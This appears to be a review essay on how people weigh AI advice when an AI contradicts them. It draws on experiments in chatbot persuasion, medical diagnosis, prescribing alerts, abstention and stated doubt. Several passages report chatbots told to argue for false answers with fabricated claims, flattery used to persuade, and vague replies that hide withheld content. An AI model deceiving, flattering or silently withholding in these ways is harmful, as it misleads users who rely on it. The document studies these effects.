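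People seem to use the chatbot's arguments to decide which contradictions to believe. In the third experiment, students who never saw the correct answers accepted 81% of the chatbot's true contradictions and 48% of its false ones during the first four conversations. With one-line hints, which gave them nothing to examine, the rates were 25% and 32%.

People may find it harder to tell true contradictions from false ones when the advisor is a skilled arguer, though. In the fourth experiment, human advisors succeeded with 65% of true contradictions and 33% of false ones, compared with 78% and 63% for GPT-5. The gap between true and false contradictions was smaller for GPT-5, but not significantly so. Human advisors succeeded least often, 26% of the time, when defending a false answer that they had rejected themselves.

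GPT-4.5 sometimes conceded, almost always when it was defending a false answer, which signaled that the answer was false. Without those conversations, the pooled advantage for true claims fell just short of significance (*p* = .053). GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations. An ordinary chatbot isn't instructed to defend wrong answers, so it may back down more often than these models did, which would make false contradictions easier to spot. But a sycophantic chatbot would also back down from true contradictions.

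When a chatbot's first message flattered the person it was contradicting, the odds that it would persuade them were about 2.5 times as high, even after the researchers accounted for how the person had opened the conversation. Flattery has no bearing on whether the chatbot is right. The researchers didn't assign it at random, so it may not have caused the difference. Still, a chatbot can flatter people while contradicting them, so users who take an objection as proof that an AI isn't flattering them may be mistaken.

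The main reason for caution about all four experiments is that the chatbots were told to persuade. Those arguing for false answers made false statements in 94% of those conversations, whereas an ordinary chatbot's mistakes are usually inadvertent and may come with more hedging. Conversations in the first experiment also averaged only 1.2 minutes, and people had all five in one session, which is far less experience than months of daily use. The first three experiments used students at a single American university, and nobody earned anything for correct answers. The effect of feedback on a chatbot's record reappeared among the online adults, who were older, but the finding that people learn nothing without feedback comes only from the students.

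### Agreement as a stand-in for accuracy

People who never find out the right answer can still judge an AI by comparing its answers with their own. *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024) explains why this can work. Two people who are usually right will often agree because they are responding to the same facts, while their separate mistakes make them disagree. Someone who is usually right will therefore agree more often with a more accurate advisor.

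Suppose a user is right on a share *a* of yes-or-no questions, an AI is right on a share *b*, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) of the questions. A user who is right 70% of the time will agree on 62% of questions with an AI that is 80% accurate, and on 54% with one that is 60% accurate. Over enough questions, the user could tell the two AIs apart without seeing the correct answers.

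How well this works depends on the user. Each extra point of accuracy in the AI adds 2*a* − 1 points of agreement:

| User's own accuracy | Agreement with an AI that is 60% accurate | Agreement with an AI that is 80% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 58% | 74% |
| 70% | 54% | 62% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 46% | 38% |

If users judge an AI by how often it agrees with them, a user who is right half the time learns nothing about its accuracy. A user who is usually wrong will think the more accurate AI is worse, because it agrees with them less often.

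This probably explains much of why the students in Jones and colleagues' second experiment learned nothing from the chatbot's record. Half of the confident answers they discussed were right, so every chatbot agreed with them on two out of four, however accurate it was. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their design may have removed this source of information. That makes their experiment an unusually hard test, because people who feel sure are more often right on everyday questions. An always-wrong chatbot would contradict them on most of those questions, and they would soon realize it was unreliable.

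The first of Pescetelli and Yeung's three experiments shows that people can learn without feedback in easier conditions. Its 46 participants did the dots task described earlier, and their own answers were right about 70% of the time, but this time the advisors' answers didn't depend on theirs. Participants rated the more accurate advisors higher and were influenced more by them, and feedback made no significant difference. However, they made 500 judgments, while the students had only four conversations, and in the group without feedback the effect of accuracy on ratings was not quite significant when tested separately (*p* = .07).

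Pescetelli and Yeung argue that people give more weight to an advisor's agreement on questions where they feel sure of their own answer. Someone who is certain of an answer can conclude that anyone who disagrees is wrong, but can learn little from disagreement over a guess. To test this, the researchers created three advisors who were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often overall. The "bias-sharing" advisor was more likely to back a participant's right answer when the participant felt sure of it. The "anti-bias" advisor was more likely to do so when the participant felt unsure, and the third advisor's agreement didn't depend on the participant's confidence.

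The bias-sharing advisor had the most influence among the 23 people without feedback and the least among the 25 with feedback. Feedback seems to have taught people to value an advisor who told them something they didn't already believe. The evidence is only suggestive, because without feedback the bias-sharing advisor's lead over the anti-bias advisor was not significant, even in a one-sided test (*p* = .07).

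The form of the advice can also reveal its quality. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, asked people to estimate when historical events took place. Jones and colleagues report that the advice was a year with a range around it, and that participants could tell good advisors from bad ones without feedback. They might have noticed a very wide range, or an absurd guess such as 1450 for the signing of the US constitution. Advice that only picks one of two options gives no such clue, and a chatbot can give plausible reasons for an absurd answer.

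Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that people form an opinion of an advisor quickly, and that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. So if users judge an AI by whether it agrees with them, a few objections could undo the good reputation it gained from many agreements.

### How a good correction can cost an AI its reputation

When people judge an AI's accuracy by whether it agrees with them, they see it as less reliable after it corrects a mistake they were confident about. Corrections help most when the user is confident and wrong, which is also when they most lower the user's opinion of the AI.

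In Lu and Yin's speed-dating experiment, the first 20 questions were ones that people tended to feel sure about, though the majority was right on only 14 of them. The three models were equally accurate, but people whose model agreed with them more often thought it was more accurate and were more likely to consider it competent and reliable. A perfect model would have agreed with the majority on 14 questions and corrected it on six. To people judging by agreement, it would have looked worse than a model that repeated the majority's answer every time, including the six mistakes.

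Feedback can determine whether a correct objection harms or improves the AI's reputation. In the earlier example of a competent AI and a guesser, an objection to an answer the user was 90% sure of lowered the chance that the AI was competent from 50% to 34%. If the user then learns that the AI was right, that chance should rise to 62%.

The user in this example reasons correctly, but the 90% confidence they start from is too high. When Jones and colleagues' participants were at least 90% confident in an answer, they were wrong 45% of the time. A user who knew they were wrong that often would lower their estimate of the chance that the AI is competent only from 50% to 48%. Overconfident people therefore lose trust in an AI over contradictions that should hardly affect their opinion of it.

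Jones and colleagues' second experiment fits this account less well. The chatbot contradicted two answers that students felt very sure about, but their willingness to follow it did not systematically decline. However, the students heard an argument, while Lu and Yin's participants saw only a prediction. Someone who accepts a correction no longer thinks of it as the AI's mistake, so the AI may lose credibility only when its corrections fail to persuade. It would then still lose the most credibility with people who hold most firmly to their wrong answers.

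In Lu and Yin's third experiment, people who disagreed with the model on questions they felt sure about relied on it less if most of their agreements with it had also been on such questions. These disagreements made no difference if most of their agreements had been on questions they felt unsure about, perhaps because they had never formed a high opinion of the model.

A damaged reputation matters more when users can switch to another AI. In nine experiments with 360 people, Jaquiery and Yeung let participants get to know two advisors and choose between them. When one advisor was more accurate and the other agreed more, participants who had received feedback overwhelmingly chose the accurate one. The preferences of participants without feedback varied widely. This suggests that, without feedback, some people would leave an AI that corrects them for one that shares their mistakes, while others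 can sense accuracy well enough to stay.

### How much feedback is enough

People may not need to see the answer to every question to judge how much to rely on an AI. In their second experiment, Lu and Yin told 466 people the model's overall accuracy on the first 20 questions, either 50% or 80%. After that, people's reliance depended on this figure, and how often the model had agreed with them no longer had a significant effect. A single trustworthy score could therefore keep an AI from seeming unreliable when it rightly contradicts its users. Published test results might do the same for a chatbot, if the test resembled what its users ask about. But people can learn from a score, as from a track record, only how often to follow an AI, not which of its contradictions to believe.

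People may not use good advice well even when they have full information. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) had 89 people judge which way a cloud of dots was moving, with advice from seven artificial advisers in turn. The advisers differed in accuracy and in how well their stated confidence matched it. Participants saw the correct direction after every judgment, and the researchers compared participants' final answers with the best possible answers given the same information.

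Participants gave more weight to better advisers but still gave too much to their own judgment, which made them substantially less accurate than they could have been, especially with the best advisers. They also didn't consistently apply what they knew about an adviser's general quality from one judgment to the next. In a second experiment, Zonca and colleagues told participants how good each adviser was and how good the participants themselves were, but the same errors remained.

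These people often failed to follow good advice, whereas Jones and colleagues' students relied too much on bad advice. The form of the advice may explain some of the difference. The dot advisers gave an answer and a confidence level but no reasons. The one-line hints were similar, and students usually ignored those too. A chatbot that explains its objections may persuade people to take good advice they would otherwise resist, but its fluency also helps it talk them out of correct answers.

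## Whether contradiction corrects more errors than it causes

Even people who can't tell good contradictions from bad ones correct more errors than they introduce if the AI is right in most disagreements. Suppose that in 100 disagreements, the AI is right 80 times and the user 20 times. If the user accepts the AI's answer half the time, regardless of who is right, they correct 40 errors and abandon 10 right answers, so contradiction corrects four errors for each one it causes.

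So people show any judgment only if their ratio of errors corrected to errors caused is higher than it would be if they gave way to the AI at random.

### Doctors who disagree with an AI

Some of the clearest counts come from medicine, where researchers can compare a doctor's diagnoses before and after seeing the AI's. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, had 13 doctors classify 100 endoscope images of eardrums as showing a perforation, fluid behind the eardrum, or neither. Three months later, the doctors diagnosed the same images again with the AI's answer on the screen. The AI was right on 95 of the 100 images and gave no reasons or confidence level.

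The doctors made 1,300 assessments, and in 499 of them the doctor's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. The doctors accepted the AI's answer in 79.2% of these disagreements. Their final diagnosis was right in 95.9% of the cases where they accepted it and 31.7% of the cases where they rejected it.

| | Professors (3) | Senior residents (5) | Junior residents (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements with the AI | 76 | 187 | 236 |
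| Accepted the AI's answer | 65.8% | 84.0% | 79.7% |
| Right after accepting | 96.0% | 96.8% | 95.2% |
| Right after rejecting | 42.3% | 46.7% | 16.7% |
| Switching gap | 61 to 65 points | 64 to 74 points | 29 to 49 points |
| Accuracy before and after | 78.7% to 89.7% | 65.0% to 93.8% | 54.4% to 86.6% |

The switching gaps are ranges because the published counts don't show whether the AI was right in some of the cases where the doctor rejected its answer and was wrong. The ranges are fairly narrow because the AI erred on only five images. For all 13 doctors together, the gap was between 52 and 63 points, several times the 14 points that Berger and colleagues found across ten datasets.

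When the AI disagreed with them, the doctors corrected 379 errors and abandoned 13 right answers, a ratio of 29 to 1. The AI was so accurate that doctors who deferred to it at random would have had a ratio of about 10 to 1. The real doctors therefore showed judgment about when to defer, and they did so quickly, taking a median of three seconds per image.

Junior residents had the most room to improve and improved the most, but they were the worst at deciding when to reject the AI's answer. When they did reject it, they were right only one time in six. The professors made fewer errors to begin with, so the AI had fewer to correct and more chances to talk them out of a right answer. Some of them had correctly judged that an ear had neither condition, then changed their minds after seeing the AI's diagnosis.

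Results were much less encouraging in a study of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) analysed how 22 doctors judged videos of the condition with and without an AI that marked suspicious areas. The counts below come from 1,034 pairs of diagnoses.

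| | Non-experts (18) | Experts (4) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong at first, AI right | 183 | 57 | 240 |
| Doctor corrected the error | 70 (38%) | 16 (28%) | 86 (36%) |
| Doctor right at first, AI wrong | 52 | 18 | 70 |
| Doctor abandoned the right answer | 15 (29%) | 5 (28%) | 20 (29%) |
| Switching gap | 9 points | 0 points | 7 points |

Contradiction did more good than harm here almost entirely because the AI was usually right. The doctors corrected 86 errors and abandoned 20 right answers, a ratio of more than 4 to 1. Switching at random would have produced a ratio of 3.4 to 1, because the AI was right in 240 of the 310 cases. The switching gap of 7 points is well within what chance could produce. Always deferring to the AI would have left the doctors right in 77% of these cases instead of 44%.

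When Roser and colleagues interviewed the doctors afterwards, many couldn't say why they had disregarded the AI, except that it "did not feel right". Their confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right to change their diagnosis. On a scale from 0 to 9, it rose from 3.44 to 4.23 when they corrected a wrong diagnosis and from 2.80 to 3.77 when they abandoned a right one, although the second rise was based on only 31 cases and was not significant. Whether the AI's marking stayed on the screen or flickered was a useful clue. It was steady in 82% of the successful corrections and 37.5% of the mistaken changes.

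The ear doctors may have judged the AI's contradictions so much better partly because the two studies defined a right answer differently. For the eardrums, it was whatever two experienced specialists had independently seen in the same image, and Yi and colleagues left out every image on which the two disagreed. A doctor who looked again after a contradiction could often see that the AI was right. In the Barrett's study, the right answer came from examining tissue under a microscope, and a second look at the video may not have revealed it. If this explanation is correct, contradiction helps people tell when the AI is right if it points them to something they can check for themselves.

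Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 clinical studies and found that experts tended to trust AI less than non-experts did. In five of the ten studies that looked at clinicians' decisions, experts also followed its advice less often. They therefore miss some good advice, but two studies found that they were also less likely to follow bad advice. Clinicians who were less sure of their first decision were more likely to change it.

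Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports a similar pattern. Fluent explanations of wrong AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by about 21%. Experienced physicians held steady, while medical students deferred more. However, experience is not a dependable safeguard. In a trial described in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI could consult ChatGPT about six fictitious patients. Those who received suggestions with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free suggestions.

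### The missing comparison

These studies recorded what happened when an AI contradicted doctors. Neither the ear study nor the Barrett's study included an AI that didn't contradict doctors, so neither can show that willingness to contradict improved the diagnoses.

Doctors change their minds without prompting. In the ear study, they completely abandoned 46 correct diagnoses, and in 33 of those cases the AI had agreed with them. Yi and colleagues attribute this to ordinary inconsistency over three months. The doctors presumably would have corrected some of their errors without the AI too, and because everyone did the AI session second, some of the improvement may have come from practice or from remembering the images.

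Contradiction surely had some effect, since the Barrett's doctors abandoned 29% of their correct diagnoses when the AI was wrong and under 2% when it was right. But AIs and doctors mostly disagree about hard cases, where doctors would have been more likely to change their diagnoses anyway.

A second difficulty is that the AI supplied information as well as disagreement. An AI that highlighted a suspicious patch of tissue without offering a diagnosis might have corrected just as many errors. And because every doctor used the same AI, the studies can't show whether its disagreement made doctors more inclined to believe it on other cases, as the credibility view predicts.

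*AI Knows Best?* (2025) included a group without AI in an experiment on judging how well tutors teach. On questions that the AI got wrong, people who saw its suggestions made significantly more errors than people who saw none, so the wrong suggestions caused errors. When the AI gave only a label, experienced tutors were wrong on 66% of these questions and members of the public on 75.5%.

The laboratory results also may not carry over to hospitals. Only two of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed took place in real clinical settings. They also cite trials of working systems in which clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their own judgment, so the contradictions did not improve patients' outcomes.

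### Arguments against the AI's own advice

An AI can also give reasons why its own recommendation, such as a diagnosis, might be wrong. Researchers call this a counter-explanation. When the AI has just contradicted the user, a counter-explanation is often an argument for the user's original answer.

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested whether such arguments help most when people trust the AI too much. Members of the public answered two-option school science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. In each of 30 rounds, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and stated confidence, and made a final choice. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The researchers simulated the AI to control its accuracy, which was 71% in most experiments.

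Trust and reliance were more closely linked here than in the studies described earlier, probably because participants rated their trust again after every round. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

The researchers then had the AI adapt to these ratings. It added a counter-explanation when trust was above 8 and an explanation supporting its answer when trust was below 5. To measure the effect, they added the share of wrong advice that people followed to the share of right advice that they rejected. This total equals 100 minus the switching gap, so a lower total means that people are better at telling right advice from wrong.

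Counter-explanations reduced the total by 19% to 36%, depending on the task, when trust was high, and supporting explanations reduced it by 9% to 38% when trust was low. In a further experiment with a real language model, Llama 3.1, the total when trust was very high or low fell from 83.5% to 68.2%. The switching gap therefore roughly doubled, from 16.5 to 31.8 points, one of the clearest improvements in discrimination in these experiments.

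Counter-explanations helped less when they appeared in every round. When the AI was overconfident and people trusted it highly, seeing counter-explanations every round left people worse off than seeing none. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people stop reading such warnings closely when they see them all the time.

Some of the benefit may come from slowing people down. Participants who received supporting explanations had to wait 15 seconds before making their final choice, and in a separate experiment, a 10-second pause with no explanation also reduced over-reliance when trust was high. But telling people with low trust that the AI was "thinking" did not help, so a delay alone doesn't seem to make people accept good advice.

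This method would be hard to use outside the laboratory. The AI knew how much people trusted it because they told it after every question, and they could judge well because they had just seen the right answer. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from the interaction alone, and the best correlated at only about 0.5 with people's own ratings. The groups were also small, with 20 or 30 people each. The researchers also acknowledge that high trust isn't always a mistake, because an AI that is much better than its user deserves it.

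A prompt can make people question an AI's advice without giving them an argument against it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested such prompts on people reviewing an AI's plan for a piece of writing. A prompt to examine the plan's assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without making the task feel more demanding. But participants thought a prompt with "what if" questions was more helpful.

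### Devil's advocates

A devil's advocate argues against a position whether or not it is mistaken. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommender*, compared an AI in this role with one that simply gave its own answer. They asked 140 people to sort 20 short news items into business, entertainment and politics. Everyone answered first, then received help from one of three kinds of AI, and then gave a final answer:

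- The recommender gave its own answer and highlighted the words for and against it.
- The analyser highlighted the evidence for and against every category and picked out two likely ones without recommending either.
- The devil's advocate highlighted evidence against the user's answer and suggested an alternative, even when the AI agreed with the user.

The AI behind these roles was 90% accurate for some participants and 65% accurate for others, and participants knew which accuracy theirs had. People could sort about 80% of the items correctly without help, so about four in five of the devil's advocate's objections were unwarranted.

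The devil's advocate reduced over-reliance. With the less accurate AI, people gave fewer wrong final answers on the items the AI got wrong than they did with the recommender. But they made more errors on the items it got right, because the objections led them to doubt correct answers. Their final accuracy was significantly lower than with the recommender when the AI was more accurate, and significantly lower than with the analyser when it was less accurate. Participants were also reluctant to keep using the devil's advocate, whether the AI was more or less accurate.

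Ma and colleagues' measures of over-reliance and under-reliance include cases where the user and the AI agreed from the start, so a switching gap can't be calculated from them. The over-reliance figures for the 90% accurate AI are especially uncertain because it was wrong on only two of the 20 items. Still, the results support the earlier arithmetic about an AI that automatically takes the opposite side.

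The effect of a devil's advocate also seems to depend on what it argues against. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, had 120 small groups predict whether defendants would reoffend, with advice from a statistical model. In most groups, a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 joined the discussion as a devil's advocate and argued against either the model's prediction or the group's initial majority view. Some versions raised three objections at the start and then said nothing more, while others kept responding to what people said.

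Of the four versions of the devil's advocate, only the one that kept arguing against the model's prediction made groups significantly more accurate than groups without one. Arguing against the majority, which is closer to contradicting the user, had no significant effect. This fits Srinivasan and Thomason's finding that an AI can help by casting doubt on advice that people might otherwise accept too easily.

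The evidence is weak, though. The improvement was barely significant (*p* = .047), and with four versions tested, one such result could easily be due to chance. None of the versions significantly reduced how often groups followed wrong predictions, which was the researchers' main hope. The chatbot also tended to repeat itself.

The groups that argued with the persistent critic of the model were the most accurate, but their members rated their own success lowest. They also found their teammates' contributions less useful than people in groups without a devil's advocate did. Chiang and colleagues suspect that constant argument made the discussion unpleasant even as it improved the decisions.

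### Committing to an answer first

Many designers ask people to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, hoping this will make them think harder about whether to change it. But it might just make people stubborn. If they become equally reluctant to accept right and wrong advice, they will adopt fewer of the AI's mistakes but also correct fewer of their own.

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) offers some evidence of this stubbornness. Participants read transcripts, guessed whether the speaker was lying, and then saw an AI's guess. When they didn't know how accurate the AI was, they switched to its guess in 22% of transcripts if it was a poor lie detector, 24% if it was middling and 25% if it was good, and these differences were not statistically significant. A better AI is right in more of its disagreements, so people who could recognise correct advice should have switched to its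 guess noticeably more often. They did switch more when they felt unsure or found the transcript difficult, so they were responding more to their own doubts than to the quality of the advice.

Answering first may also protect users less when the AI knows their answer. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), some participants gave an answer and then read an explanation of why the AI's choice was better than theirs. Earlier research had found that people who answered first were less likely to follow wrong advice, but these participants followed it about as often as people given an ordinary explanation. The researchers suspect that addressing participants' own choices made the explanations more persuasive, and that this cancelled out the benefit of answering first.

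A chatbot that contradicts someone does much the same thing, responding to the answer the person has just given and explaining what is wrong with it. This may be part of why Jones and colleagues' chatbots talked so many people out of right answers, while one-line hints mostly did not.

It is also unclear whether people should always answer before seeing the AI's recommendation. Answering first had mixed effects in the rearrest experiment described earlier. Jackson and colleagues found only one clinical study that compared the two orders, and clinicians in that study performed better when they saw the recommendation first. If the AI is much more accurate than the clinician, anything that makes the clinician less willing to switch to its answer will do harm.

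### Flags, false alarms and silence

A system that flags errors contradicts people only when it detects a possible error. People can over-rely on it by acting on a mistaken flag or by assuming that everything is fine because there is no flag. The second mistake is easier to overlook because nothing happens when the person makes it.

Software for prescribing drugs is a good place to study both the errors that contradiction corrects and the errors it causes. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) had 120 medical students in the last two years of their degrees prescribe drugs for nine fictitious patients. Each patient's list included one drug that would be dangerous for them. In a third of the cases the software checked nothing, and the students knew this. In another third it flagged the dangerous drug, and in the rest it flagged a safe drug instead.

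| Alerts | Missed the dangerous drug | Left out the safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 7% |
| Correct | 8% | 5% |
| Faulty | 78% | 64% |

Correct flags cut the share of dangerous drugs that the students missed from about half to a twelfth. But when the software failed to flag a dangerous drug, the students missed it far more often than with no software, even though they had a drug reference one click away and the researchers had told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check. Interruptions and longer drug lists made no significant difference.

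These figures give a rough idea of how good a flagging system has to be. Suppose it flags a share *h* of dangerous drugs, and people miss 8% of the flagged drugs and 78% of the rest. Without the software they miss 49%, so it reduces misses only if *h* is above about 41%. A system that caught a third of the dangerous drugs would make prescribing more dangerous, even if all its flags were correct. People might become more careful, but only after finding out how much the system missed.

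This calculation doesn't include the errors that false flags cause. Students were almost nine times as likely to leave out a safe drug when the software wrongly flagged it, which can also be a serious error if the patient needs the drug. They could override any alert by giving a reason, but they followed false alerts in nearly two-thirds of cases.

Lyell and colleagues' design can't show how much harm came from the software's silence alone, because in every faulty case the software both missed a danger and gave a false alert. Each patient had exactly one dangerous drug, so a student who had dealt with the false alert may have thought the problem was solved and stopped looking. A version in which the software gave no alerts at all would separate the two effects. Students might then miss fewer than 78% of the dangers, or more than 78% if false alerts also make some people more careful.

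When a chatbot points out some of a user's mistakes, the user may take its silence about the rest of the work as approval, which is as risky as it was with the critiquing systems described earlier. Someone who asks a chatbot to check a contract and sees that it found two bad clauses may not read the others carefully.

The Barrett's study offers slight evidence of the same effect. The doctors' first diagnosis was wrong in 324 cases. They corrected 36% of the 240 errors where the AI was right, but only five (6%) of the 84 where the AI was also wrong. Some of those 84 cases were probably so hard that a second look would not have helped. But the doctors' confidence generally rose when they had the AI's help, and a doctor who feels surer of a wrong diagnosis has less reason to look again.

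## Whether declining to answer or admitting doubt has the same effect

When an AI has low confidence in its answer, it has other options besides agreeing with the user or contradicting them. For example, if someone asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together, it can decline to answer because its confidence is low, which researchers call abstention, or it can answer and express doubt. It can also refuse on safety grounds, which looks much like abstention, although the chatbot may be able to answer correctly.

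Declining to answer or admitting doubt can disappoint users, as contradicting them does, so it might suggest that the AI isn't just trying to please. People might then believe its other answers more, as the credibility view predicts. But neither response tells users that they are wrong, so if either improves reliance, it must do so differently from a correction.

### What users can infer from silence and doubt

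In the earlier example, the user is right on 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions and the AI is right on 80. Suppose the AI has good reason to doubt its answers to 20 questions and would get only half of those right. It is right on 70 of the other 80, or 87.5%. The table assumes that the user adopts every answer the AI gives without expressing doubt and uses their own answer otherwise.

| What the AI does | Accuracy of the answers it gives without doubt | User's score |
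|---|---|---|
| Answers everything with the same confidence | 80% | 80 |
| Abstains on the 20 doubtful questions | 87.5% | 82 |
| Answers those 20 but admits doubt | 87.5% | 82 |
| Refuses 20 questions on safety grounds | 80% | 76 |

If an AI declines to answer when it is unsure, users have good reason to trust its remaining answers more, because it has held back its weakest ones. A safety refusal gives them no such reason, since it doesn't depend on whether the AI knows the answer. A user who sees only "I can't help with that" may not know which kind of refusal it is.

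Stated doubt can also help users decide which contradictions to believe. The user and the AI in this example disagree on 44 questions. The AI is right in 28 of the 34 disagreements where it is confident and in 4 of the 10 where it admits doubt. A user who believes only the confident contradictions accepts 28 of the 32 right ones and 6 of the 12 wrong ones, a switching gap of about 38 points. If the AI instead declines to answer when it is in doubt, the user can get the same score by accepting every contradiction, because the AI has already withheld the doubtful ones.

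These benefits depend on the AI expressing doubt about the answers most likely to be wrong. If it expressed doubt at random, its other answers would be no more accurate than before, and a user who ignored the doubtful ones would score 76, as with the safety refusals.

### Whether refusals make other answers more believable

People don't seem to think better of an AI for refusing to answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 Americans 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the answers, half of which were deliberately false. Depending on the group, the AI answered every question, refused two or refused four.

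Participants rated the refusing AIs' answers as no more accurate than those of the AI that never refused (*p* = .79), and no more confident. They were right about accuracy, because the researchers had spread the refusals evenly over the questions, so half of the remaining answers were still false. The experiment shows that people don't automatically take refusals as a sign of care. It didn't test whether they would notice if an AI declined the questions it would have answered wrongly.

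Participants also disliked refusals. An unexplained refusal scored about 1.2 out of 5 for satisfaction, lower than the false answers, even though participants recognised that the false answers were less accurate than the true ones. Giving a reason, such as conflicting information, raised satisfaction to 1.9 when the AI refused twice but made no significant difference when it refused four times. However, a false answer can do more harm than a refusal. Nahar and colleagues cite research on an AI-generated persona that sometimes made up answers to unanswerable questions. Users accepted these invented answers more than half the time.

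Participants disliked individual refusals, but most rated the AI as a whole about the same whether or not it refused. However, people with a strong need for definite answers rated the refusing AIs 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale, and they were also worse at telling true answers from false ones. The people most put off by refusals may therefore be among those who most need protection from false answers.

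The wording of a safety refusal affects people's reactions a good deal. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) had 480 people judge replies to requests that could be innocent or malicious. For example, participants imagined asking for classic jokes, either for a light-hearted book or to turn them into insults. They preferred full compliance whichever motive they had been given. The best-liked alternative was "partial compliance", a vague reply that gave general information without mentioning that anything was held back. It reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

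Giving a vague reply that withholds part of the answer may keep users happy, but it does little to help them judge what they have been told. Someone who doesn't realise that anything was withheld may assume the reply is everything the AI knows. Neither experiment measured whether people followed the AI's advice afterwards, so their results concern attitudes rather than reliance.

### A financial adviser that sometimes stays silent

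*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) measured what people do after an AI abstains. It analysed eight financial decisions by each of 455 people, such as how to invest $5,000 for three to five years. Every decision had two good options and two or three poor ones. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice. They never found out which options were good.

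Both groups received advice on the first two decisions. Over the next four, one group's AI displayed "No advice available" on two randomly picked decisions. The other group's AI always gave advice, and on two randomly picked decisions it recommended a good option that the person hadn't chosen. On each of the last two decisions, both AIs recommended a good option that the person hadn't chosen, and the researchers recorded how often people switched.

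| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts: accepted the final advice | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else: accepted the final advice | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Self-rated experts: mental burden (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.14 |
| Everyone else: mental burden (1 to 5) | 2.81 | 2.81 |
| Self-rated experts: confidence in the final advice (0 to 100) | 77.7 | 76.5 |
| Everyone else: confidence in the final advice (0 to 100) | 69.1 | 65.4 |

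Abstention raised later acceptance by about 15 points among the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest, and lowered it by about 5 points among the other 340. The difference between these two effects was significant (*p* = .016), but the 5-point drop alone was not. Unlike self-rated skill, people's actual accuracy on the earlier decisions didn't predict how they responded to abstention.

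Abstention seems to have kept the experts receptive to the AI's corrections rather than made them more receptive. Wolczynski and colleagues looked at decisions where an expert had first chosen a poor option. Before the abstentions began, experts accepted the correction 61% of the time with the AI that would later abstain and 57% of the time with the one that always advised. Afterwards, the figures were 67% and 41%.

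The researchers attribute this to the effort of evaluating advice. Someone with a firm opinion has to compare it with every recommendation and decide which to trust, and may eventually stop bothering. When the AI occasionally abstains, they get a break from that effort. People who feel less sure of themselves don't, because without advice they have to work through an unfamiliar problem alone. Abstention lowered burden ratings only among the experts, which fits this account.

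But the researchers estimated that reduced burden accounted for only about 2.3 of the 15 points. Participants also rated the burden after making all their decisions, so those who had found the advice easy to accept may have remembered it as less tiring.

Greater credibility doesn't seem to explain why the experts took more of the abstaining AI's later advice. The instructions described any advice it gave as "high-confidence, high-value input", which should have made it easy to see its abstentions as a sign of quality. Yet the experts were no more confident in its recommendations than in those of the AI that always advised, and they had accepted advice from both about equally often until the abstentions began.

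Wolczynski and colleagues also tested another possible explanation, that the experts grew tired of being contradicted, and found no evidence for it. The AI that always advised disagreed with people about three times in the first six decisions, compared with once for the abstaining AI. But experts who had met more disagreement from the always-advising AI did not later accept less of its advice (*p* = .95). Among the non-experts, more disagreement went with more acceptance later.

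This evidence is weaker than it looks, because everyone with the always-advising AI got the same two extra contradictions. The totals differed only because some people chose more poor options elsewhere and the AI corrected them more often. The analysis therefore shows that warranted contradictions didn't put the 55 experts off, but it provides little evidence about the extra ones, in many of which the AI asked people to swap one good option for another. Separating the effects of silence and needless contradiction would require a third group whose AI agreed with good choices on those two decisions.

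More important for appropriate reliance, all the advice was sound, so an expert who switched more often could only improve a poor choice or exchange one good option for another. The experts with the abstaining AI made more good final choices (87%, against 78% with the other AI), but they might also have followed bad advice more readily if they had received any. The experiment shows that abstention can reduce under-reliance among confident people, but not whether it helps them reject bad advice.

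### Answers that come with doubt

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, put stated doubt through a more demanding test, with wrong answers as well as right ones. They asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four questions and wrong on the other four. For some, half the answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", while others saw impersonal doubt, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems". The researchers placed the doubt at random, so it did not indicate which answers were wrong.

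| | Matched the AI when it was right | Matched the AI when it was wrong | Answers correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 35% | 74% |
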